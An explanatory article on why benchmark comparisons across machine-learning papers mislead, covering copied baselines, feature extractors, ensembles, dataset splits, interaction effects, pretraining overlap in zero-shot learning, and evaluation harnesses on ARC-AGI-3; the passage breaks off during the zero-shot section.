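# Comparing benchmark results across machine-learning papers: feature extractors, ensembles and dataset splits

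## What a table of benchmark results compares

A benchmark in machine learning is a public test on which researchers compare systems built for the same task. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give it four parts: a learning problem, a dataset with a fixed division into training and evaluation data, a metric that turns a system's answers into a score, and a public ranking. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. A system has to name the digit in each image, and its score is the share of test images it gets right. The best systems now reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard MNIST as essentially solved. The practice goes back to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, needed a way to judge whether the AI projects it paid for were making progress. It had researchers work on concrete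 problems with shared data and scored them on data they had not seen. Beating the state of the art, the best score reported so far, has since become the main way to justify a new algorithm.

### From a dataset to a score

Researchers usually divide a dataset into three parts. The system learns from the training part, and its builders use the validation part to choose between settings, such as how long to train. They keep the test part out of both steps and publish the system's score on it. A division of the dataset is called a split, and a standard split is a published one that everyone working on the dataset should use. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that "anything goes on the training set," and systems are ranked by their results on the test set.

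In the simplest case the score is an average. For a system $f$, test items $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and a function $\ell$ that measures how wrong an answer is, Freiesleben and Zezulka write the error on a test set $D_e$ as

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

This number estimates the error the system would make on fresh data from the same source. The estimate is sound if nobody used the test items to build the system, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. A results table puts two such numbers next to each other so that readers can judge which method is better. For that comparison, $D_e$ and $\ell$ must also be the same in both rows, and the two systems must differ only in the method, the part that the new paper claims as its contribution.

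The rows for comparison are the baselines, which are earlier or simpler methods. Researchers can rerun a baseline under their own conditions or copy its score from an earlier paper. Copying saves time and money, and it has become common. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) reviewed 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that copying was rare before 2015. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared against copied scores, and 38.5% declared one method superior although the systems had used different data or prepared it differently.

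A score copied from another paper may have been computed differently, even if the metric has the same name. Marie and colleagues took the output of one Japanese-to-English system, which scored 25.5 on BLEU, the usual translation metric, and changed only how they processed capital letters, punctuation and word boundaries before scoring. The same translations then scored as high as 27.8.

*Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Li, 2014) includes both kinds of baseline in one table. It compares a new system for matching sentences to photographs with an older one of Karpathy's. In the older paper, that system ranked the right sentence first for 14.2% of test images. Karpathy and Li reimplemented its training objective in their own setup, with different word vectors and larger internal representations, and got 19.2%. Their new system reached 22.2%, a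 gain of 8 points over the copied baseline and 3 over the rerun one.

How often copied or rerun baselines go wrong depends on the field, and the evidence is mixed. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, collected 252 results on satellite images that at least two papers report for the same model, dataset and type of evaluation. The median disagreement was a reassuring 0.1 points, although copied numbers necessarily agree. In 47 cases the disagreement was 5 points or more, and for one model on one crop-mapping dataset, papers report both 30.1 and 62.2. In machine learning on graphs, Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, found that 67.1% of papers contain at least one result significantly worse than one that another paper had already published under the same method's name. Readers cannot always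 tell whether a baseline was copied or rerun. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of work on a technique for datasets with one rare class, describes baseline results that exactly match an earlier paper's on nine datasets, with no statement that they were copied.

### Three differences in one captioning table

Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) were unusually open about all this in *Show, Attend and Tell*, a paper on image captioning, in which a system writes a sentence about a photograph. In most neural captioning systems of the time, a network trained beforehand on other data, called the feature extractor, turned the image into numbers, and a decoder turned the numbers into words. A feature extractor is frozen if its weights stay fixed while the new method is trained on top of it, and fine-tuned if they are trained further.

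Xu and colleagues proposed a decoder with attention. Before each word, it assigned new weights to 196 separate regions of the image, whereas earlier decoders mostly worked from a single summary of the whole image. The "soft" version blended the regions according to the weights, and the "hard" version picked one region at random, using the weights as probabilities. They used VGG, a network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, as the feature extractor and kept it frozen.

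They scored captions with two metrics. BLEU-4 looks at runs of one, two, three and four words. If $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs in the generated captions that also occur in captions written by people, then

$$\text{BLEU-4} = (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

usually multiplied by 100. Many versions add a penalty for short captions, which Xu and colleagues left out. METEOR, the other metric, matches single words and gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems.

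Xu and colleagues listed three obstacles to a fair comparison before presenting their results. First, the same decoder scores higher with a newer feature extractor such as VGG or GoogLeNet than with the older AlexNet. Second, they reported a single model, while some competitors reported an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several trained networks into one answer. This tends to help because the networks make partly different mistakes. Third, two of their three datasets, Flickr30k and COCO, had no standard split, so they used the one that Karpathy and Li had made public.

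Their main table uses a symbol to mark each of these differences. Two of the competitors on COCO, the largest of the datasets, used AlexNet: Chen and Zitnick's system and the one in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (Fang, Gupta and colleagues, 2014). The others were Karpathy and Li's system, Google's NIC from *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014), and a log-bilinear model by Kiros, Salakhutdinov and Zemel.

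| System | Marked differences | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Zitnick | AlexNet | – | 20.41 |
| Fang and colleagues | AlexNet, split | – | 20.71 |
| Karpathy and Li | none | 20.3 | – |
| Google NIC | ensemble, split | 24.6 | – |
| Log-bilinear model | none | 24.3 | 20.03 |
| Soft attention (new) | | 24.3 | 23.90 |
| Hard attention (new) | | 25.0 | 23.04 |

Two rows have no mark for features, ensembling or split, so they can be compared directly with the attention models. On COCO, soft attention matches the log-bilinear model on BLEU-4 and hard attention beats it by 0.7 points. The METEOR gains are larger, at 3.9 points for soft attention and 3.0 for hard attention. On the two smaller datasets, hard attention leads the log-bilinear model by 3.6 BLEU-4 points on Flickr8k and 2.8 on Flickr30k. The direct comparisons therefore support attention fairly well overall, but rather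 weakly on BLEU-4 for COCO.

In the other unmarked row, hard attention leads by 4.7 points. Xu and colleagues' table lists Karpathy and Li's system at 20.3, but a revised version of Karpathy and Li's paper lists it at 23.0, which would cut the lead to 2.0. The system may have improved between versions, or the scoring code may have differed, and neither is among the three differences that the table's symbols mark.

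The comparison with NIC puts the new method at a disadvantage, because NIC used an ensemble and the new method is a single model. The new method's 0.4-point lead therefore, if anything, understates its improvement. The different dataset split could favor either method. NIC's score also depends on the source. The 2014 *Show and Tell* reports 27.7 for NIC on its own test images, well above any score in Xu and colleagues' table.

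The mismatch in the AlexNet rows favors the new method. Soft attention scores 3.2 METEOR points above Fang and colleagues' system, but that lead can't be treated as the effect of attention. Fang and colleagues also report a version of their system with fine-tuned VGG features that scores 23.6, only 0.3 below soft attention. That version may postdate the table, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the extractor, because the AlexNet result came from an earlier build that searched the image differently. Xu and colleagues said that they compared directly only with results on comparable features and noted AlexNet scores only for METEOR. They also left out BLEU comparisons where they had not confirmed that the other group's scoring code matched theirs, which is why that column has gaps.

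Xu and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, different splits "do not make a substantial difference in overall performance". They gave no figures, so the claim still needs testing. Test sets varied widely in size. Karpathy and Li used 5,000 COCO images, Vinyals and colleagues used 4,000 drawn at random, and Fang and colleagues used about 20,000. Size alone strongly affects some metrics. When Karpathy and Li ranked sentences for 1,000 COCO images, the right one came first 38.4% of the time. With 5,000 images, this fell to 16.5% because there were more wrong sentences to choose from. BLEU has no such built-in dependence on test set size, so Xu and colleagues could be right about captioning scores even if their claim doesn't hold in general. On satellite data, *Analemma ∞* (2026) lists the split among the unstated choices that change scores by several times the gap between the two best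 models.

### Taking a reported gain apart

The differences in the captioning table suggest a simple piece of bookkeeping for any claim that a new system beats an old one:

$$\text{reported gain} = \text{method} + \text{feature extractor} + \text{ensembling} + \text{split} + \text{chance}.$$

Each term on the right is the number of points that one difference contributes. Chance covers a network's random starting weights, the order of its training data, and which items landed in the test set. In a matched comparison, everything except the method is the same, so the three middle terms are zero. Chance remains, and only repeated runs show how large it is. Karpathy and Li give standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.0 points for their ranking scores across their five best models. Xu and colleagues give one number per row, so their table doesn't show whether a lead of 0.4 or 0.7 would hold if the models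 were trained again.

The equation is a guide to what to look for, and one should not expect the terms, measured separately, to add up. Take a baseline and two changes to it, a new method $A$ and a better extractor $B$. Write $s_0$ for the baseline's score, $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the scores with one change, and $s_{AB}$ for the score with both. Then

$$s_{AB}-s_0 = (s_A-s_0) + (s_B-s_0) + I, \qquad I = s_{AB}-s_A-s_B+s_0.$$

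The last term, $I$, is the interaction between the two changes. It is negative if they correct the same mistakes, because the second one added has fewer left to correct. It is positive if one change helps only when the other is present. In both cases, the method's effect depends on what else is already in the system.

Improvements can deliver less together than their separate gains predict, or more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study of language-model training, measures how much each improvement reduces the computing needed to reach a given quality. Multiplying the separately measured factors predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, but the improvements together produced a 7.9-fold reduction. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), a paper on tracing which parts of a network produce its output, found the opposite. It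 makes three changes to an older method. Each change alone helped little and inconsistently, but all three together improved results by far more than the sum of their separate gains.

Captioning supplies a worked example with a puzzle in it. Google's team entered an improved NIC in the 2015 COCO captioning challenge and tied for first place. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), in *Show and Tell*, a follow-up with the same main title as the 2014 paper, listed what each improvement had brought:

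| Change | BLEU-4 points |
|---|---|
| Better image model | 2 |
| Smaller beam | 2 |
| Fine-tuning the image model | 1 |
| Scheduled sampling | 1.5 |
| Ensemble of 15 models | 1.5 |

The image model is the feature extractor. The team replaced GoogLeNet with a newer network that made fewer errors on ImageNet, and later fine-tuned the new network along with the decoder. Scheduled sampling trains the decoder to continue increasingly often from its own previous word, as it must in use, instead of from the correct one.

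The system picks words by beam search. At each step, it extends each of the $k$ most probable unfinished sentences by one word, then keeps the best $k$ results. A larger $k$ makes the search for the model's most probable sentence more thorough. The 2014 system used $k=20$, after a test in which $k=1$ scored about 2 points lower. For the challenge, the team tried more values and was surprised to find that $k=3$ worked best. They explained that either the model had overfitted its training captions or the most probable sentence is not the one people prefer.

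Of these points, 3 came from the feature extractor and 1.5 from ensembling. Anyone who uses the final score as a baseline, or as evidence for NIC's basic design, is counting 4.5 points that are unrelated to how the decoder works.

The five entries sum to 8, and Vinyals and colleagues also write in the text that BLEU-4 improved by 8 points. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they list the original system at 27.7 and the improved one at 32.1 on COCO's development set, a gain of 4.4. On the official test set, whose answers the organisers withheld, the original scored 27.2, according to the 2014 paper, and the winning entry scored 30.9, a similar gain of 3.7.

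Part of the missing 3.6 points may be due to interaction between a better image model and fine-tuning, since both improve what the decoder receives. Part may be double counting. The 2014 paper states that its results already include "a few BLEU points" from ensembling and dropout, a technique against overfitting, so the 15-model ensemble did not start from a single model. The 8 points may also be measured from a different baseline. Xu and colleagues and Karpathy and Li list NIC at 24.6, which is 7.5 points below 32.1, a gap close to the figure in the text. The 8 points may therefore run from an earlier version of NIC than the one listed at 27.7, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic. For the joint effect of the five changes, 4.4 is the safer number, because both of its scores come from the same table and development set.

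## Gains that come from a better feature extractor

Of the improvements to Google's captioning system, the two that concerned the image network brought 3 BLEU-4 points, and a rival decoder would probably have gained from them too. Many machine-learning systems have the same two-part design:

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; z=\phi(x)\in\mathbb{R}^d \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{y}=h(z) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{score}.$$

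The extractor $\phi$ turns the input $x$ into a feature vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, and the method $h$ turns $z$ into the answer $\hat{y}$. The score depends on both $\phi$ and $h$, but papers usually attribute it to $h$ alone.

### What the extractor contributes

The method can use only the differences between images that $z$ preserves. No method will reliably separate photographs of two bird species if they produce nearly the same numbers, but almost any method will work if each species forms its own tight cluster. The nearest-centroid classifier, one of the simplest methods, averages the feature vectors of each class's labelled examples and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. It has nothing else to learn, so its score is close to a direct measure of the extractor's quality.

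Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, tried this classifier with 25 extractors. In few-shot classification, a system sorts images into classes that were absent from its training, using a handful of labelled images from each. Their tasks, drawn from nine datasets, had five classes with five labelled images each. Accuracy ranged from 51.4% with the weakest extractor to 83.0% with the strongest, a difference of almost 32 points. Changing the method while keeping the extractor moved accuracy by 10 to 15 points.

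Several properties of the extractor contribute to that range, and architecture is the most familiar. Replacing a four-layer network with the deeper ResNet-12 raised accuracy from 58.5% to 67.0%, with the same training images and objective.

To see what pretraining data contributes, Luo and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet. Adding classes helped far more than adding images of classes already present. The average error on new tasks fell roughly as a power of the number of training classes $N$,

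$$E \approx a\,N^{-b},$$

so each doubling of the classes cut the error by about the same proportion. For networks trained by ordinary classification, the correlation between $\log N$ and $\log E$ was −0.999. The rule failed on some kinds of image. For handwritten characters and skin lesions, the error fell at first and then rose again as the training set grew.

The training objective matters as well. Six versions of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, had the same basic architecture and were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, but their scores ranged from 68.4% to 79.8%. A paper that describes its extractor only as a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet therefore omits a detail that can change the score by about 11 points.

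Image resolution and feature size affect accuracy more directly. A 224×224 image has about seven times as many pixels as an 84×84 one, and the markings that distinguish two similar birds may disappear at the smaller size. A ResNet-18 produces 512 numbers per image and a ResNet-50 produces 2,048. The longer vector gives a simple classifier more dimensions along which to separate classes, but it also makes overfitting easier when there are very few labelled examples.

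Finally, fine-tuning lets the extractor adjust to the new task. With one ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, logistic regression (a linear classifier) on frozen features reached 79.6%, while fine-tuning the whole network reached 84.9%. Fine-tuning beat logistic regression for all 25 extractors, by at least 4.5 points.

### Six methods on five extractors

A paper that proposes a new few-shot method can report any of these gains even if the method didn't cause them. In *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much the methods themselves contribute. They implemented six methods in one code base and ran each with five networks of increasing depth.

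Two of the six methods are simple. Baseline trains a network to classify the training classes in the usual way, freezes it, and fits a new linear classifier to the few labelled examples. Baseline++ replaces the linear classifier with one based on the angle between vectors, which pulls images of the same class closer together. The other four methods use meta-learning, training on thousands of small practice tasks built like the test tasks. MatchingNet compares a new image with every labelled example, ProtoNet compares it with each class's average, and RelationNet trains a small network to make the comparison. MAML trains starting weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few further steps.

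The classes in *mini*-ImageNet are more varied than those in CUB. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, which Chen and colleagues split into 100 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. *mini*-ImageNet has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals with 600 images each, split 64, 16 and 20 in the same order. Each test task presents five unseen classes, with one or five labelled examples of each, so guessing would average 20% accuracy. Every figure is an average over 600 such tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.1 points on either side. The interval accounts for variation among test tasks but not for variation from retraining the networks.

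Chen and colleagues first checked their versions against published scores on *mini*-ImageNet, and none of the meta-learning methods fell more than 2 points short. Their plain baseline scored 62.5% with five examples per class, while an earlier paper had listed it at 51.0%. Most of the difference came from data augmentation, the random crops, flips and colour changes that are routine in training image networks. Without it, their version scored 54.5%. Anyone who copied the earlier figure was comparing new methods with a baseline score that was more than 11 points too low.

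They compared the methods under equal conditions, first on a four-layer network, Conv-4, and then on deeper ones. The table shows the results for the shallowest and deepest networks in two of their four settings.

| Method | CUB, 1 example: Conv-4 | CUB, 1 example: ResNet-34 | *mini*-ImageNet, 5 examples: Conv-4 | *mini*-ImageNet, 5 examples: ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.1 | 68.0 | 62.5 | 73.5 |
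| Baseline++ | 60.5 | 68.0 | 66.4 | 76.2 |
| MatchingNet | 60.5 | 73.5 | 63.5 | 68.3 |
| ProtoNet | 50.5 | 72.9 | 64.2 | 74.7 |
| MAML | 54.7 | 67.3 | 62.7 | 65.9 |
| RelationNet | 62.3 | 69.7 | 66.6 | 69.6 |

On CUB, RelationNet leads the plain baseline by 15.2 points when both use a four-layer network, but by only 1.8 when both use ResNet-34. The four-layer result alone therefore makes learned comparison look more useful than it is with the deeper network. The baseline on ResNet-34 also beats every method on four layers. A paper that ran the baseline on ResNet-34 and copied the other methods' four-layer scores could report 68.0 against 62.3 and claim the state of the art, even though the baseline is the weakest method when all of them use four layers.

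The gap between the best and worst method, in points, changed as follows at each depth:

| Setting | Conv-4 | Conv-6 | ResNet-10 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 1 example | 15.2 | 10.7 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| CUB, 5 examples | 15.2 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| *mini*-ImageNet, 1 example | 7.2 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| *mini*-ImageNet, 5 examples | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 10.3 |

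Chen and colleagues attribute the shrinking gap on CUB to a smaller spread of feature vectors within each class. Baseline++ and several meta-learning methods help largely by making each class more compact. A deeper network also does this, which they confirmed with a standard measure of cluster tightness. The methods therefore have less left to correct, and the interaction between method and network depth is negative.

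The networks in the table differ in image resolution as well as depth. The ResNets received images of 224 by 224 pixels and the four-layer network images of 84 by 84, so the step from Conv-6 to ResNet-10 changes both. The step from Conv-4 to Conv-6 only adds layers, and it cuts the CUB gap with one example from 15.2 to 10.7 points. Depth therefore explains at least part of the effect, but these figures don't show how much of the rest is due to higher resolution.

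On *mini*-ImageNet with five examples, the gap widens instead. The plain baseline gains 10.9 points from the shallowest network to the deepest, while MAML gains 3.2 and RelationNet 3.0. RelationNet falls from first place to fourth, and the baseline rises from last to third. Chen and colleagues suspected that the cause was the variety of classes in *mini*-ImageNet, where the test classes resemble the training classes less than one bird species resembles another.

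Chen and colleagues trained few-shot classifiers on *mini*-ImageNet and tested them on CUB's birds, using ResNet-18 and five labelled examples per class. The plain baseline scored highest at 65.6%, followed by ProtoNet at 62.0%, RelationNet at 57.7%, MatchingNet at 53.1% and MAML at 51.3%. They attribute the baseline's lead to the fact that it fits a new classifier to the new classes, whereas the meta-learning methods mostly reuse a procedure learned on the old ones. MatchingNet and MAML both improved considerably when given extra training steps on the labelled examples, which supports this explanation, although the same treatment could hurt ProtoNet when the old and new classes were similar.

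### Do rankings survive a change of extractor?

In Chen and colleagues' *mini*-ImageNet experiment, the methods shared an architecture, but each meta-learning method trained its own weights. In the reversals, a method could therefore have fallen behind because it used good features poorly or because it had learned poor features.

Luo and colleagues separated the effect of the feature extractor from that of the adaptation method. They combined each of a set of trained extractors, including several produced by meta-learning, with eight ways of adapting to a new task. An extractor that did well with one adaptation method nearly always did well with the others, and the best adaptation method for a weak extractor was usually the best for a strong one. They concluded that the two choices were uncorrelated, so researchers could improve each on its own.

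That helps anyone reading mismatched tables, but their criterion was lenient. They counted two extractors as properly ordered if, for every adaptation method, the supposedly better one scored higher or the confidence intervals overlapped. Even by that standard, their results contain an exception. With MatchingNet's way of comparing images, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by ProtoNet's procedure scored 63.7%, while a smaller network from a method called FEAT scored 65.4%. After fine-tuning, the ResNet-50 led 78.4% to 76.8%. The confidence intervals don't overlap in either comparison. The order of extractors usually seems to stay the same across adaptation methods of this kind, but this isn't guaranteed for a particular pair.

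Stable rankings also don't make a comparison fair when each row of a table uses a different extractor. Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuning was the best way to adapt nearly all of the 25 extractors, although the field had long regarded it as prone to overfitting on a few examples. They attributed this reputation partly to comparisons that used different extractors for different adaptation methods, as in the original paper on their test collection. Two later papers, which proposed fine-tuning only part of the network, used strong extractors for their own methods but copied the old scores for full fine-tuning. When Luo and colleagues tested both approaches with the same CLIP extractor, a network trained on images paired with text, full fine-tuning scored 90.3% and the partial version 87.7%. Poor tuning had also contributed, because earlier researchers had typically used one learning rate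 for the whole network, and full fine-tuning did considerably better with a smaller rate for the extractor than for the new classifier.

The best design choices within a method can also depend on how the feature extractor was trained. The original ProtoNet paper, which trained its network from scratch, found that straight-line distance between feature vectors worked better than cosine similarity, which compares only their directions. Ramalho, Sousbie and Peluchetti (2019), in *An empirical study of pretrained representations for few-shot classification*, tested seven pretrained extractors on 14 datasets and found that cosine similarity was consistently better. They had expected this, because an ordinary classifier never trains its features to cluster by straight-line distance. Two papers could therefore disagree about which distance is better and both be right for the extractors they used.

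### Frozen and fine-tuned networks in a pneumonia benchmark

Two papers can name the same network but use it differently. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight pretrained networks, running each once with the extractor frozen and once fully fine-tuned. Both runs used the same architecture, split, augmentation and training schedule. The data was a public collection of children's chest X-rays, and the task was to tell pneumonia from normal lungs.

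Their main metric was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen pneumonia image gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^{+})>s(x^{-})\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x^{+})=s(x^{-})\big).$$

AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. Fine-tuning changed it by 0.044 on average. The largest change was 0.103, for EfficientNet-B0, whose AUROC rose from 0.790 to 0.893.

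The eight fine-tuned architectures tested by Vangala and colleagues score from 0.893 (EfficientNet-B0) to 0.974 (ViT-B/16), a spread of 0.081. The paper gives the spread as 0.026 and, comparing the effect of fine-tuning with that figure, concludes that the training policy matters more than the choice of network. Leaving out the two weakest networks gives a spread of 0.028, close to the stated figure, but the paper doesn't describe any such exclusion. The average effect of fine-tuning is about half the full spread, which is still far too large to leave out of a comparison.

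Whether fine-tuning helps depends on the metric. It never lowered AUROC, though DenseNet-121 stayed at 0.946. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of pneumonia and normal images that a system classifies correctly, rose for four networks and fell for four, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.087 for EfficientNet-B0 to a loss of 0.061 for DenseNet-121. The two metrics can move in different directions because balanced accuracy needs a cut-off between the two diagnoses and AUROC doesn't. Moving the cut-off from the default to a value chosen on validation data changed balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average, without any change to the network.

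Fine-tuning also changed the ranking of the networks. By balanced accuracy, DenseNet-121 was the best of the eight when frozen and second to last when fine-tuned, while ResNet-50 rose from fifth to first. By AUROC, DenseNet-121 fell from second to sixth and ViT-B/16 rose from fourth to first. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the test set has 618 images, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.02 in each AUROC, and DenseNet-121's balanced accuracy varied considerably between training runs. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the large gains of the weakest networks.

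### Why subtracting a fixed amount doesn't work

A better feature extractor improves different methods by different amounts, so a reader can't correct a mismatched table by subtracting a fixed number from the rows that used it. In Chen and colleagues' results, moving from Conv-4 to ResNet-34 on CUB with one example adds 22.5 points to ProtoNet, 20.8 to the plain baseline and 7.4 to RelationNet. On *mini*-ImageNet with five examples, it adds 10.9 points to the baseline and 3.0 to RelationNet.

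The interaction term puts this more exactly. Let $s_0$ be the plain baseline on Conv-4, $s_A$ RelationNet on Conv-4, $s_B$ the baseline on ResNet-34 and $s_{AB}$ RelationNet on ResNet-34. The gain from the method on the better extractor is

$$s_{AB}-s_B=(s_A-s_0)+I.$$

A fixed correction is valid only if $I=0$. If the method helped on the old extractor, the ranking reverses as soon as $I$ is negative and larger in size than the original gain. For *mini*-ImageNet with five examples,

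$$I = 69.61-66.60-73.45+62.53=-7.91,$$

so RelationNet's lead of 4.07 points over the baseline becomes a deficit of 3.84. Estimating $I$ takes all four scores, and a mismatched table supplies only two of them, $s_0$ and $s_{AB}$. Someone has to run the missing combinations.

### When the extractor is the contribution

Researchers who build extractors can fairly argue that a better extractor is a real advance, and that it may help more people than another method built on top of an old one. Luo and colleagues' figures support this, since the extractor affected accuracy about twice as much as the adaptation method did. Someone using a finished system has little reason to care which part improved it. Papers on metric learning, which trains networks to place similar items close together, and on satellite-image models have also had to work out which part of a system produced the gains.

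To test a claim about a feature extractor, researchers have to keep the method the same while changing the extractor. They should preferably do this with several methods, in case the new extractor happens to suit one of them. The extractors can differ in size or pretraining data if the claim is that the new one is useful, but they have to match in both if the claim is that a particular architecture or training objective is better.

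With a nearest-centroid classifier, CLIP scored 83.0% in Luo and colleagues' comparison, against 80.7% for a network with the same ViT-B architecture trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, while ImageNet has a little over a million labelled photographs. CLIP's lead is evidence that it is a better starting point for these tasks, but because the amount of data differs so much, it is weak evidence on whether learning from text is better than learning from labels. Similarly, Ramalho and colleagues tested a network pretrained on 950 million Instagram images before ImageNet. It did especially well on birds, cars and flowers, but it was also more than three times the size of the ResNet-50 in the same comparison.

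A high score on ImageNet is weak evidence of a better general-purpose extractor. Luo and colleagues tested 36 networks trained on ImageNet's labels. Few-shot accuracy on aircraft, birds, textures, fungi and flowers rose with ImageNet accuracy only until ImageNet accuracy reached about 77%, the level of the best networks of 2017. Above that, networks that did better on ImageNet tended to do worse on the new tasks. For 32 networks trained without labels, ImageNet accuracy remained a good guide to few-shot accuracy. An extractor's builders therefore need to test it on several tasks unlike the pretraining data and check that it hasn't been trained on the test classes.

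### The harness around a language model

In comparisons of language models, the counterpart to the extractor is the harness, the software that feeds tasks to a model, gives it tools and scores its answers. The roles differ because the company usually wants credit for the model, and readers overlook the harness. As with an extractor, one score measures both together, and changing one can alter how much the other contributes.

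ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a clear example. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model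 produced about a sixth as much output.

OpenAI argued that its settings were the fairer test because they match how people use the model in its products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard approach without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. Both positions are reasonable, because a common harness is suited to comparing models under equal conditions, while a provider's own harness is better for finding out what a customer can get from the product. A common harness can still favour a model whose training happens to fit it.

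ARC Prize has since adopted both. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and its Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting:

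| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter raises the best score by 37 points. The effort setting also seems to matter far more on the standard harness, where scores range over 45 points, than on the adapter, where they range over 3. The adapter's range is small partly because scores near 100% have little room to differ. Still, a researcher who tested reasoning effort on only one harness would reach a conclusion that doesn't hold on the other.

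The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for declaring the era of artificial general intelligence on the strength of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. The warning about the harness is right, but the headline goes too far. On the standard harness, without the adapter, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so the newer model was much better. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% gives a gain of 92 points, of which 55 remain when both models use the standard harness.

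The leaderboard makes that mistake easy. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores in a single column, with 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, and doesn't mention the harness used for either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that results may come from either harness.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. For November, the column lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes the 100% to the provider adapter, but the column has no label for the harness used with Fable. If Fable also ran with an adapter, each model used memory features that its own provider designed, and OpenAI's lead of about 2 points reflects both the model and its set-up.

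## Feature extractors pretrained on the test classes

A results table can mislead even when every row uses the same feature extractor, if that extractor learned from classes that the benchmark treats as new. This problem, called pretraining overlap, is most serious in zero-shot learning, where a system has to recognise classes for which it had no training images.

The system needs some other information about the new classes, usually a list of attributes. A person who has never seen a zebra could pick one out from the description "like a horse, with black and white stripes", and a zero-shot system does something similar with numbers. Let $a_y$ be the attribute vector of class $y$ and $\phi(x)$ the extractor's output for image $x$. Many methods learn a matrix $W$ from the training classes and then choose the best-matching test class:

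$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y\in Y_{\text{test}}}\ \phi(x)^{\top}W\,a_y.$$

If no zebra was used to fit $W$, a correct answer seems to show that knowledge about other animals carried over. But $\phi$ had training classes too, so the inference needs two conditions:

$$Y_{\text{train}}\cap Y_{\text{test}}=\varnothing \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y_{\text{pretrain}}\cap Y_{\text{test}}=\varnothing.$$

Researchers generally kept the test classes out of the data used to train the zero-shot model. Test classes in the extractor's pretraining data are easy to miss, because somebody else trained the extractor, and a zero-shot paper may start from a downloaded file of feature vectors. Some standard splits are also older than the extractors. The split for AWA1, a dataset of animal photographs, comes from work that used hand-crafted image features, which involve no pretraining.

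### Thirteen methods on old and new splits

In *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), Xian, Lampert and colleagues checked the second condition and found that popular benchmarks violated it. They tested 13 methods on five datasets with attributes. AWA1 covers 50 kinds of animal, aPY has 32 classes of objects and animals, SUN has 717 types of scene, and CUB is the bird dataset used in few-shot learning. They created the fifth, AWA2, from new photographs of the same 50 animals as AWA1, because AWA1's photographs weren't publicly available and nobody could run a newer extractor on them.

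All methods used the same features, 2,048 numbers per image from a frozen ResNet-101 pretrained to classify 1,000 ImageNet classes. Those classes included six of AWA1's ten supposedly unseen classes: chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus.

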